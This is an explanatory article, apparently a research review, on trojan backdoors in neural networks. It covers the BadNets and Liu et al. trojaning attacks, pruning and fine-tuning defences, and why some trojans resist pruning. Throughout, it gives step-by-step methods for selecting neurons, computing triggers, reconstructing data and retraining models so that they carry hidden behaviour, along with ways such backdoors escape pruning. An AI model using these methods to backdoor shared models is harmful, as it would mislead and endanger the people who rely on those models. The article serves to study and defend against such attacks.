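# Trojan attacks that retrain a neural network around chosen neurons, and how far they resist pruning

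## Neural networks, hidden triggers and pruning: the background

A trojaned neural network behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, and then gives an answer that an attacker chose. Yingqi Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, showed that an attacker can trojan someone else's trained network without any of its training data. The attacker picks a few internal neurons, computes a trigger that excites them, and retrains the later part of the network so that those neurons lead to the chosen answer. Pruning, a common defence against hidden behaviour, disables neurons that ordinary inputs barely activate. In later tests, these trojans were harder to prune away than simpler ones, but easier to repair with brief retraining. Researchers have offered several conflicting explanations for the difference.

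### Neurons, layers and labels

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Numbers go in at one end, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and a label comes out at the other, such as the name of the person in it. The unit of the chain is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The number that results is the neuron's activation. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before it. In the notation of Kang Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, layer $i$ computes

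$$a_i = \phi(w_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

where $a_{i-1}$ is the list of activations from the previous layer (for the first layer, the input itself), $w_i$ holds the weights, $b_i$ holds the biases, and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. A common choice for $\phi$ is the ReLU, which turns any negative total into zero and leaves other totals alone. A neuron can therefore be completely silent on a given input. Kang Liu and colleagues call such a neuron dormant, and the word also serves for neurons that stay close to zero on ordinary inputs.

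Suppose a tiny network classifies a three-pixel image as either a stop sign or a speed-limit sign. Pixel 1 is fully bright (1), pixel 2 is half bright (0.5), and pixel 3, in the corner, is normally dark (0). Three neurons take these values as input.

| Neuron | Weights on pixels 1, 2, 3 | Bias | Activation, corner dark | Activation, corner bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
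| B | −1, 2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0, 0, 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron A computes 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 1.5. The corner is dark, so the total for neuron C is −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. Suppose the output layer uses A's activation as the score for "stop sign" and the sum of B's and C's activations as the score for "speed limit". The scores are then 1.5 and 0.5, and the network outputs the label with the higher score, "stop sign".

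Real networks get their weights from training. A computer runs through many labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights and biases to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones. The resulting networks are far too large to read like the table above. The face recogniser that Yingqi Liu and colleagues attacked, for example, has 38 layers and 15,241,852 neurons. In image networks, many of the layers are convolutional, meaning that one small set of weights slides across the whole picture. Research on pruning usually counts the whole output of one such set, called a channel, as a single neuron.

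### Hidden triggers and the BadNets recipe

The last column of the table shows the effect of a hidden trigger, the corner pixel. When that pixel lights up, neuron C rises from 0 to 3, the scores become 1.5 and 3.5, and the network classifies the stop sign as a speed-limit sign. "Speed limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants whenever the trigger is present. C is a backdoor neuron because the hidden behaviour depends on it. Anyone who tests the network only on images with dark corners will find nothing wrong.

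Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, got real networks to learn such a rule from their training data. They copied a random share of the training images, stamped a small patch on each copy, changed its label, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In some cases they also had to change the training settings, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights, to get the network to learn from this mixture. The network learns to associate the patch with the false label in the same way as it learns to associate a loop and a tail with the digit 9. The result is a patch-trigger backdoor, which is the standard comparison for the trojaning attack.

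Gu and colleagues first tested handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this spot was always dark in the original images. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09% of the stamped images escaped the false label. A second test used photographs of American traffic signs with one of three triggers, a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Between 90.3% and 94.2% of stamped stop signs were classified as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. But accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to between 76.3% and 84.7%. A careful user with an honestly trained network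 for comparison might notice that drop. Gu and colleagues also stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign network, the researchers found three groups of neurons that, much like neuron C, became active if and only if the trigger was present. These neurons still fired for the trigger after the final layers had been retrained on Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, the retrained network was slightly more accurate than one without the backdoor (74.9% against 72.7%), but on signs carrying the trigger it was less accurate (61.6% against 70.2%).

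Writers on the subject use "backdoor" and "trojan" almost interchangeably. For example, *A Survey on Neural Trojans* (Yuntao Liu, Mondal and colleagues, 2020) describes the same kind of hidden functionality as BadNets, learned from a few malicious samples mixed into the training data. Yuntao Liu, Kang Liu and Yingqi Liu lead three different groups, all cited as "Liu et al."

### Three attackers

The attacker with the least access can only slip examples into somebody else's training set. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied this case for face recognition in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assuming that the attacker knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. When the trigger was a pattern, about 50 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate above 90%, and an insider on a data-collection team could add that many. In one version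 the pattern was a pair of reading glasses, and the model identified different wearers as the same person. When the attacker wanted only inputs resembling one particular image to trigger the backdoor, five samples in a training set of about 600,000 were enough.

BadNets assumes much more access. The attacker runs the training, typically as a cloud company to which a user has sent the data and the network's design. The user gets back the weights, tests the network on images they kept back, and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The attacker can change the data and the training procedure freely, and can even set weights by hand, but cannot change the network's design or see those test images.

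The trojaning attacker starts with a fully trained model and can read and change every weight, but has no access to the training or test data. Yingqi Liu and colleagues considered this realistic because people who publish models usually withhold the data for privacy or copyright reasons. Ready-made models were already in considerable demand in 2018. In the slides for their conference talk, Liu and colleagues cite over 16,000 downloads of Mozilla's speech recogniser DeepSpeech in two months. An attacker could take such a model, alter it and republish it. The alteration takes minutes to hours, whereas the original training may have taken weeks or months.

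Later classifications separate these situations. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) sorts them by whether the user obtains data, computing power or a ready-made model from a third party. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes control of the training data from control of the model and classifies the trojaning attack as model poisoning. Researchers still study attackers who have a finished model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes an attack on the weights of AI agents through neurons that matter little to ordinary predictions, and leaves open whether pruning would remove it.

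Kang Liu and colleagues tested defences against an attacker who controls the training, reasoning that defensive work should face the more powerful opponent. That attacker does have more access. But a trojan built without the training data, around neurons the attacker chose, may be encoded differently in the network from one created by ordinary training, so a defence that works against ordinarily trained trojans may not work against it.

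### Pruning, first for economy and then for security

Engineers pruned neural networks to save memory and computing time before anyone did so for safety. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015) describes a procedure that finds unimportant connections, removes them and retrains what remains. On two image networks, it cut the number of connections by a factor of 9 to 13 with no loss of accuracy. *Network Trimming* (2016) applied the idea to whole neurons. It found 631 neurons in the image network VGG-16 whose activation was zero more than 90% of the time. Such neurons contribute very little to later layers, so the network can mostly do without them.

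The step from there to a defence is short. If a network has idle neurons, and if a hidden behaviour lives in neurons that only the trigger wakes, then removing the idle ones should remove the behaviour as well. Kang Liu and colleagues turned this into a procedure:

1. Run clean inputs through the suspect network and record each neuron's average activation.
2. Disable the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
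3. After each removal, measure the accuracy on clean inputs, and stop when it falls below a limit fixed in advance.

They pruned only the last convolutional layer, where removing neurons affects behaviour more. In the toy network, neuron C has an average activation of zero on clean images, so it is pruned first. The score for "speed limit" then falls back to 0.5 when the corner is bright, and the network again classifies the stop sign correctly.

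Two measures show whether a defence has worked. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target label. An attacker wants both to be high, while a defender wants to preserve clean accuracy and reduce attack success to zero. Some attacks have no target label and only aim for wrong answers. For these, Kang Liu and colleagues define success as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered inputs to accuracy on clean ones, so an attack scores 100% if the network misclassifies every triggered input. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) adds a control that runs the same triggered inputs through a clean network, because some might receive the target label from any network.

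Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs use, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the attack success rate drops while clean accuracy holds. Eventually it reaches neurons that clean inputs need, clean accuracy starts to fall, and the defender stops. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate, so they have to prune as far as clean accuracy allows and hope that this is far enough. Kang Liu and colleagues allowed clean accuracy to fall by 4%, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* allows 5%.

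Fine-tuning is the other standard repair. The defender continues training the network for a short while on clean data, making smaller adjustments than in the original training. This takes longer than pruning but much less time than training from scratch. Kang Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a network called AlexNet in under an hour, whereas training it from scratch can take more than six days. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that fine-tuning is bound to succeed given enough time, because it eventually becomes full retraining, so a fair test must limit its length. Fine-pruning means pruning the network and then fine-tuning it.

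*SoK* (2025) reviewed how 183 papers evaluated their backdoor defences and found a reliance on outdated attacks and easy datasets. It concluded that the usual tests may substantially overestimate how well defences work.

### Why pruning might fail

Pruning by average activation assumes that backdoor neurons are idle on clean inputs, but they need not be. In the toy network, an attacker could instead give neuron B a weight of 3 on the corner pixel and disconnect neuron C from the output. Every activation on clean images stays the same as before. When a stop sign has a bright corner, B's activation rises from 0.5 to 3.5 and the network again classifies it as a speed-limit sign. Pruning C now does nothing to remove the backdoor, and pruning B leaves the network unable to recognise speed-limit signs.

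The same thing happens in trained networks, sometimes without any effort by the attacker. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies an attack on spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The attack leaves all training labels correct. Pruning the least active neurons, up to a loss of four points in clean accuracy, left the attack success rate unchanged in several of the tests and did not consistently reduce it in the others. The paper attributes this to the trigger acting through neurons that also process normal inputs. The attacker neither selected neurons nor planned for pruning, so a trojan's survival alone is not enough to determine why it survived pruning.

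The question is whether neuron-targeted trojans resist pruning better than patch-trigger backdoors and, if so, why. One possible explanation is that the targeting causes the resistance, because a trigger computed from the network's own neurons ties the hidden behaviour to neurons that clean inputs need. Another is that any attacker who anticipates pruning can produce the same resistance, with any trigger, by training the hidden behaviour into neurons that the defender will have to keep. A third is that defenders rank neurons badly when deciding which to prune. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025), for instance, the ranking rule that worked best against one attack on a language model did worse than a different rule against another attack.

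## How the trojaning attack chooses neurons, builds a trigger and retrains the model

The trojaning attack starts from a trained network, without any of its training data. The attacker first chooses a target label and a trigger mask, the region of the input where the trigger may lie. They then compute the trigger, reconstruct a set of training inputs from the network itself, and retrain the later layers. Yingqi Liu and colleagues released the method as a Purdue University technical report in 2017, the same year as BadNets, and presented it at a security conference in February 2018.

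The main example is VGG-Face, a public face recogniser that distinguishes 2,622 people. The target label is the actor A. J. Buckley. Before the attack, the network recognised Buckley and the actress Abigail Breslin with high confidence. It gave people outside its training set, such as Jennifer Lopez, an arbitrary name with low confidence. After the attack, it still recognised Buckley and Breslin, but when a picture of Breslin, Lopez or the director Ridley Scott carried a small semi-transparent stamp, the network labelled it "A. J. Buckley" with high confidence.

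### Choosing the neuron

A neuron is useful to the attacker only if changes inside the mask can move it. Liu and colleagues found that some neurons barely responded, however long they adjusted the input, and that these neurons had small weights connecting them to the neighbouring layers. They therefore choose the best-connected neuron in a layer. For each neuron $t$, they add up the absolute values of its incoming weights and take the neuron with the largest sum:

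$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_j |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to neuron $t$. In the three-pixel toy network, the sums are 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 for neuron A, 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 for neuron B and 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 for neuron C, so an attacker would choose C.

This rule is crude because it uses the weights of a single layer, although a neuron's connection to the input runs through every layer before it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and report that one layer was good enough in practice. The formula also contains neither the mask nor the target label, so it gives the same neuron whatever the trigger. On the face recogniser it gave neuron 81 for all three trigger shapes they tried, and on an age recogniser it gave neuron 263 for all three.

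The formula also contains no activations. The attacker does not check how active the neuron is on ordinary inputs, and could only estimate this without the training data. A defender who prunes by average activation on such inputs removes the least active neurons first, so the selection rule alone does not guarantee that the chosen neuron will survive.

Several later attacks choose neurons differently. They change weights in a computer's memory while the network is in use, and according to *Deep TROJ* (2024), they mainly rank the neurons of the last feature layer by gradient, a measure of how much a small change would affect the result.

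### Computing the trigger

The attacker sets a target value for the chosen neuron, far above its usual activation, and searches for pixel values inside the mask that bring the neuron close to it. The search minimises a cost, which is the squared gap between the target value $v$ and the neuron's activation $f(x)$ on the input $x$:

$$\text{cost}(x) = (v - f(x))^2$$

With several chosen neurons, the attacker adds up their squared gaps. The gradient of the cost shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the cost, and how steeply. The attacker fills the mask with random values, sets the rest of the input to zero, and then repeatedly moves the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the cost:

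$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(M \circ \nabla\text{cost}(x)\big)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. $M$ is the mask, written as a grid with 1 for each pixel inside it and 0 for each pixel outside, and $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The zeros in $M$ cancel every change outside the mask. The search ends when the cost is small enough or after a fixed number of rounds.

In the toy network, suppose the mask contains only the corner pixel and the attacker wants neuron C to reach 10. The neuron's activation is four times the pixel's brightness minus 1. At a starting brightness of 0.5, the activation is 1 and the gap to the target is 9. The gradient is −2 × 9 × 4 = −72. With a step size of 0.005, the brightness rises by 0.36 to 0.86 and the activation rises to 2.44. The next step would push the pixel beyond full brightness, so the brightness stops at 1, where the activation is 3.

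Falling short of the target value does not matter much. In Liu and colleagues' explanatory example, the mask is shaped like the Apple logo and the target value is 100. The search raises the chosen neuron's activation from 0.1 with the plain logo to 10, which they consider large enough. On the actual face recogniser, neuron 81 reached between 94.89 and 128.77, depending on the shape of the trigger. On the age recogniser, neuron 263 reached between 27.94 and 60.09.

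The attacker computes the trigger once, on an otherwise blank input, and can then stamp it on any picture. The better-known kind of attack instead fools an unmodified network with a small disturbance computed separately for each picture.

Liu and colleagues also argue that keeping the search inside the mask leaves the rest of the input with little influence on the chosen neuron, which makes the network's normal behaviour easier to preserve. The procedure does not ensure this, because computing a trigger changes no weights, so the neuron responds to the rest of an ordinary picture exactly as it did before.

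### Reconstructing training data

A network retrained only on stamped pictures could lose its ability to classify ordinary ones. The attacker therefore needs ordinary examples with correct labels, and generates them using the network itself. For each label, the attacker starts from some image and adjusts it by gradient descent until the network assigns that label with nearly full confidence. This time, gradient descent minimizes $(1 - p)^2$, where $p$ is the network's output for the label, and may change every pixel.

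For faces, Liu and colleagues started from the average of many faces in an unrelated public dataset, which makes the search shorter than starting from random noise. In their example, the network's confidence in the wanted label rises from 0.1 to 1. They repeated this for every label. The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person with that label, but it activates the same output. They report that networks retrained on these images are about as accurate as networks retrained on the original photographs.

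Gradient descent leaves sharp speckles in the image, and the network might learn the speckles instead of broader features. To prevent this, the attacker smooths the image after each step, replacing image $x$ with the image $y$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_n (x_n - y_n)^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(y_{i+1,j}-y_{i,j})^2 + (y_{i,j+1}-y_{i,j})^2}$$

The first sum keeps the new image close to the old one. The second penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. In one test on the face recogniser, smoothing raised clean accuracy after the attack from 69.7% to 71.4%. It barely changed the attack success rate (98.5% with smoothing, 98.9% without), so this step mainly helps the attacker avoid notice.

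### Retraining the later layers

The attacker turns each reconstructed image into two training examples. One is the unchanged image with its own label, and the other is the same image with the trigger stamped on it, labelled "A. J. Buckley". The attacker then trains the network on these pairs, starting from the original weights and changing only the layers after the chosen neuron. Retraining the whole network would take much longer, and Liu and colleagues found it unnecessary.

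Retraining therefore leaves the chosen neuron and everything before it unchanged. The trigger excites the neuron just as strongly in the original network, but there the excitation does not yet lead to the target label.

In the paper's explanatory example, four neurons feed the target label. Retraining raises the chosen neuron's weight from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the other three weights from 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. Each neuron contributes its activation times its weight to the label's score. The chosen neuron's activation is 0.1 without the trigger and 10 with it. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the other three neurons always have an activation of 1.

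| Contribution to the target label's score | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen neuron, no trigger | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Chosen neuron, trigger present | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Other three neurons | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 | 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.45 |
| Total, no trigger | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Total, trigger present | 5.7 | 10.45 |

The chosen neuron's contribution rises from 0.05 in the original network without the trigger to 10 in the retrained network with it, a 200-fold increase. The trigger accounts for a factor of 100 and retraining for a factor of 2. If the attacker had used an arbitrary logo that raised the neuron's value only from 0.1 to 0.2, retraining would have had to raise the weight to 50 to reach the same contribution. The neuron would then add 0.1 × 50 = 5 to Buckley's score on every ordinary picture, and the network would identify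 ordinary pictures as Buckley. This is essentially why Liu and colleagues compute the trigger from the network.

The reduced weights on the other three neurons compensate for the larger weight on the chosen one. Without the trigger, the total falls from 0.75 to 0.55, so ordinary pictures are no more likely than before to be mistaken for Buckley. But this works only while the chosen neuron's activation is low. With an activation of $a$, the total is $0.5a + 0.7$ before retraining and $a + 0.45$ after it, so an ordinary face that raises the activation above 0.5 gets a higher score for Buckley than it did in the original network.

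Liu and colleagues expected some drift towards the target label and proposed using it for detection. The original face recogniser's wrong answers were spread almost evenly over the labels, but among the trojaned model's wrong answers the target label was noticeably more common than the others. In his doctoral thesis, *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, Liu developed a more direct test, which stimulates individual neurons to different degrees, measures how the outputs change, and then tries to reconstruct a trigger for any neuron that looks compromised.

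In the real face recogniser, neuron 81 is in FC6, the first of three fully connected layers at the end of the network, according to the code that Liu and colleagues released. Every neuron in a fully connected layer receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Neuron 81 affects the target label through a second such layer, not through a single weight, and retraining adjusts many weights at once. Kang Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer in their defence, and that layer comes before FC6, so a defender who followed their procedure on this network would never examine neuron 81 itself.

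An attacker can also plant a hidden behaviour in a trained network without retraining it. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, found that flipping a single bit in the network's stored weights can be enough. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) describes a backdoor in a small embedded network that requires no training data or retraining because the attacker sets the weights directly.

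### Results on five networks

Liu and colleagues attacked networks that recognise faces, spoken digits, ages and the attitude of a sentence, and one that steers a simulated car. They measured attack success on inputs stamped with the trigger, using both the "original" data that came with each network and "external" data from similar collections. The attacker in their scenario would not have the original data. For face recognition, no person appears in both sets.

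| Network | Neurons | Trigger | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Success, original data | Success, external data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15,241,852 | Apple-shaped patch, 7% of the image | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Spoken digits | 4,995,700 | Noise, 10% of the sound's spectrogram | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ages | 1,002,347 | Square patch, 7% of the image | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
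| Sentence attitude | 19,502 | Five words out of 64 | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

Liu and colleagues said in their conference talk that the trigger for the spoken digits was a short "sss" at the start of the recording. The age recogniser sorts faces into eight age bands, and when the trigger was present, it put a woman over 60 in the band from birth to two years.

The sentence network classifies sentences as positive or negative, and the attack aimed to make it output "positive". The trigger in the table was the words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", starting at the 25th word. In the technical report, Liu and colleagues found that a one-word trigger succeeded on 75.3% of the original sentences and a three-word trigger on 76.6%. Because there are only two labels, the network may have labelled some of these sentences positive without any trigger.

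The researchers retrained the driving network to turn slightly right whenever a particular billboard was in view. The network outputs a steering angle between −1 and 1 instead of a label, so they measured its squared error. On the normal track, the error was 0.018 both before and after the attack. With the billboard by the roadside, it rose to 0.393. Each steering decision depends on where the previous one left the car, so the small turns added up and the car left the track.

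The attack succeeds more easily on external faces than on original ones. The network has no correct label for Jennifer Lopez, so no other label competes strongly with the target label when her picture carries the trigger. It does have a correct label for Abigail Breslin, so the trigger must outweigh the evidence for that label. In the face recogniser tests, even poor versions of the attack often scored close to 100% on external faces, so the figures for original faces are more informative.

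The table's result for faces also comes from a favourable choice of trigger, the Apple shape. With a square patch, clean accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points instead of 2.6, and the attack succeeded on 86.8% of original faces instead of 95.5%.

The main results list the Apple-shaped patch as 70% transparent, probably by mistake. In a separate test, a trigger with 70% transparency succeeded on only 36.2% of original faces. In the code that Liu and colleagues released, transparency runs from 0 (solid) to 1 (invisible), so a trigger set to 0.3 is 70% opaque.

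All of this ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory and, according to the talk by Liu and colleagues, no graphics processor.

| Time in minutes | Faces | Spoken digits | Ages | Sentence attitude | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing the trigger | 12.7 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reconstructing training data | 5,000 | 400 | 350 | 100 | 100 |
| Retraining | 218 | 21 | 61 | 4 | 2 |

Trojaning the face recogniser took about three and a half days in total, which contradicts Liu and colleagues' claim that the attack can trojan a very complex network within a day. Almost all of that time went into reconstructing an image for each of the 2,622 people, at just under two minutes per image. The speech and age networks took about seven hours each, and the other two took less than two hours.

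A variant of the attack makes the altered network look better than the original. The attacker also retrains on the public dataset that people usually use to evaluate the network. This raised clean accuracy on that dataset from 78.0% to 79.6% for faces and from 55.8% to 63.7% for ages, but the attack's success rate on original data stamped with the trigger fell to 67.2% for faces and 84.9% for ages. Liu and colleagues point out that such a network has overfitted to the dataset and may be no better on new inputs, but that a user who checks only this dataset may prefer it. *Neural Cleanse*, a paper on detecting backdoors, lists reposting an "improved" model as one way a backdoor can reach users.

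### Which neuron, how many, and in which layer

To test their selection rule, Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on the face recogniser with a neuron picked at random from FC6.

| | Random neuron | Neuron 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the start and end of the trigger search | 0 → 0 | 0 → 107.06 |
| Clean accuracy | 57.3% | 71.7% |
| Success, original data | 47.4% | 91.6% |
| Success, external data | 99.7% | 100% |

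The search had no effect on the random neuron, so its trigger was effectively an arbitrary pattern. Retraining still taught the network to respond to that pattern almost half the time on original faces, presumably through other neurons, but it greatly reduced clean accuracy. The comparison, which involves only one neuron of each kind, shows that an attacker needs a neuron that responds to the trigger. It is weaker evidence that the sum of absolute weights is the best way to find one. Neuron 81's starting value of 0 does not mean it was dormant, because the researchers measured it on the blank starting pattern, not on faces.

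Building the trigger around an inner neuron worked better in a test than the more obvious design, which computes a trigger that directly excites the output for the target label. The direct trigger raised that output to 0.987, close to its maximum of 1, but when stamped on real pictures it succeeded on only 18.7% of original faces and 39.7% of external ones. The trigger built around an inner neuron succeeded on 100% of both. Clean accuracy was 78.0% in both cases.

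The difference is that no layers come after the output, so the attacker has nothing to retrain. The trigger has to outweigh the rest of the face in a network that has not been retrained to respond to it. Liu and colleagues add that the existing link between a small patch and a given output may be so weak that no pattern in the patch could activate the output enough.

Using more neurons does not help the attack. The next table combines results from the conference paper with the age and sentence results from the technical report by Liu and colleagues. Each cell gives accuracy on clean data, followed by the attack's success rate on original data stamped with the trigger.

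| Network | One neuron | Two neurons | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 71.7% / 86.8% | 71.5% / 81.3% | 62.2% / 53.4% |
| Spoken digits | 97.0% / 100% | 97.0% / 100% | 96.8% / 100% |
| Ages | 53.0% / 98.4% | 49.1% / 98.0% | 45.0% / 86.1% |
| Sentence attitude | 75.8% / 76.6% | 75.7% / 71.7% | 75.1% / 61.5% |

Some neurons in a layer are hard to excite, and a search that tries to excite all the neurons at once does worse on the ones that matter. The speech network is the exception, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its smaller size and to most of its neurons being easy to excite. However, the age and sentence networks are even smaller, and the attack did worse on them when it targeted all the neurons. For most of these networks, then, the attack works best when it targets a single neuron. The finished trojan may still depend on other neurons in the layer, because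 the trigger may excite them too and retraining can make use of them.

Choosing a layer involves a trade-off. In an early convolutional layer, each neuron receives input from only a small part of the picture, so only a small part of the trigger can affect it. Retraining from an early layer also takes much longer. In a late layer, few weights remain to retrain, and the network becomes biased towards the target label. Liu and colleagues tested five layers of the face recogniser, from FC7 near the output back to a convolutional layer called Conv4_1, as well as the input itself. The layers in between gave the best results, and the speech and age networks showed a similar pattern. An in-between layer can still be late in the network, since FC6, which contains neuron 81, is close to the end of the face recogniser's 38 layers.

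### The look of the trigger

The attacker would like the trigger to be inconspicuous, but on the face recogniser the less visible triggers worked less well.

| Trigger on the face recogniser | Clean accuracy | Success, original data |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| Apple shape | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| Watermark across the image | 74.8% | 59.1% |
| 4% of the image | 55.2% | 71.5% |
| 7% of the image | 72.0% | 98.8% |
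| 10% of the image | 78.0% | 100% |
| 70% transparent | 71.8% | 36.2% |
| 50% transparent | 72.0% | 59.2% |
| 30% transparent | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| Solid | 72.0% | 98.8% |

The watermark performs poorly because the network's pooling layers pass on only the largest activation in each small region. A compact trigger produces the largest activations in a few regions, but a watermark is spread thinly over many, where the face behind it often produces larger ones.

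The smallest trigger also reduced clean accuracy the most, by 22.8 percentage points. Liu and colleagues explain that a small trigger makes stamped and ordinary pictures harder to tell apart. Retraining has to give two nearly identical pictures different labels, and some ordinary pictures end up with the wrong one. The age recogniser was less sensitive. In the technical report's tests, even a trigger with 70% transparency succeeded on 95.3% of original faces, which Liu and colleagues attribute to age recognition using fewer facial features than identification does.

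### Designs that failed

Liu and colleagues tried several other methods before settling on this one. The simplest was incremental learning, a family of techniques for teaching a trained network something new without the old training data. They trained the face recogniser further on stamped pictures from a public dataset, with no reconstructed images. The retrained network recognised 73.5% of clean original faces, 4.5 percentage points fewer than before. It gave the target label to 99% of stamped faces from the public dataset, but to only 36% of stamped original faces.

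Incremental learning makes small changes to the weights to preserve the network's existing behavior. These changes were too small to override a correct label that the network had learned thoroughly. Retraining on reconstructed images allows much larger changes because it also corrects any damage to the ordinary labels.

In another attempt, the researchers assumed that the attacker had obtained a small part of the training data. They trained networks with and without the trigger on increasingly large subsets of it, tracked how the weights changed as the data grew, and fitted three kinds of curve to extrapolate to the full dataset. The exponential curve did best overall, with 64% accuracy on clean original faces and 68% success on stamped ones. The quadratic curve scored 1% on both. Simple curves could not capture how the weights depend on the amount of data.

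The last failure bears most directly on the role of the chosen neuron. An attacker might prefer an ordinary company logo as the trigger because it would look more natural than a computed pattern, so Liu and colleagues tried reversing their method to start from the trigger. Again using part of the training data, they ran pictures through the network with and without a given logo and looked for neurons whose activation changed by more than a threshold on most pictures. They then increased the weights from those neurons to the labels in the last layer. The resulting model had 65% accuracy on clean pictures and a 64% attack success rate. Many neurons responded slightly to the logo, but often none responded much more than the rest. Searching for hidden factors behind the activations instead of single neurons did no better.

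The trojaning attack's designers concluded that an arbitrary trigger can hardly work, which is too broad as a general claim. Gu and colleagues easily got networks to respond to a yellow square or a picture of a flower. Their BadNets attacker has the full training data and trains every layer, so the network can develop neurons that detect the patch. The trojaning attacker doesn't retrain the early layers and has to work with the neurons that are already there.

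## What the attack changes inside the network, and what "redundant" neurons are

The trojaning attack changes some of the face recogniser's weights but keeps the same layers, neurons and connections as the published model. Retraining starts after FC6, the layer that contains the chosen neuron, so it changes only the weights leading into the last two layers. Going by the layer sizes in *Neural Cleanse*, that is about 27.5 million weights out of roughly 145 million, or just under a fifth.

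In *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks*, Jin, Wen and colleagues (2024) class the trojaning attack as "model-based". They define model-based attacks as those that manipulate the network with specially designed data or directly change its structure, but only the first half of that definition fits this attack. They also classify BadNets inconsistently, as data-driven in the text and model-based in a table. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) gives the trojaning attack a more accurate name, "parameter attack".

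### Labels, weights, added parts and circuits

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava (2020) point out in *ConFoc* that the trojaning attack differs from BadNets in its starting point, its images and its trigger. Both attackers, however, train the network on false labels. In BadNets, these labels are in the original training data. The trojaning attacker attaches them to reconstructed images, which need not be shared with anyone, so searching the original training data for mislabelled photographs would not reveal this attack.

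Other attacks do add parts. In *PoTrojan* (2018), the attacker inserts extra neurons between existing layers. "Trigger synapses" connect them to the layer before, and "payload synapses" connect them to the layer after. Jin and colleagues point out that a defender can spot such neurons fairly easily from the network's structure.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attach a small network, TrojanNet, to the victim network without changing the victim's weights. Their attacker can add neurons and connections but has no training data and cannot retrain the victim. TrojanNet has four layers of eight neurons each and takes only one patch of 4 × 4 pixels as input. Its triggers are QR-code-like patterns of five dark and eleven bright pixels in this patch. There are 4,368 such patterns, and each can have its own target label.

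The attack needs no retraining of the victim, but the attacker does have to train TrojanNet itself. The training data consist of the triggers and of patterns to which TrojanNet should not respond, such as other pixel combinations and random pieces of photographs. For these, all of its outputs should be zero. A final layer then merges the outputs of the two networks:

$$y = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\alpha\,y_{\text{trojan}} + (1-\alpha)\,y_{\text{origin}}}{\tau}\right)$$

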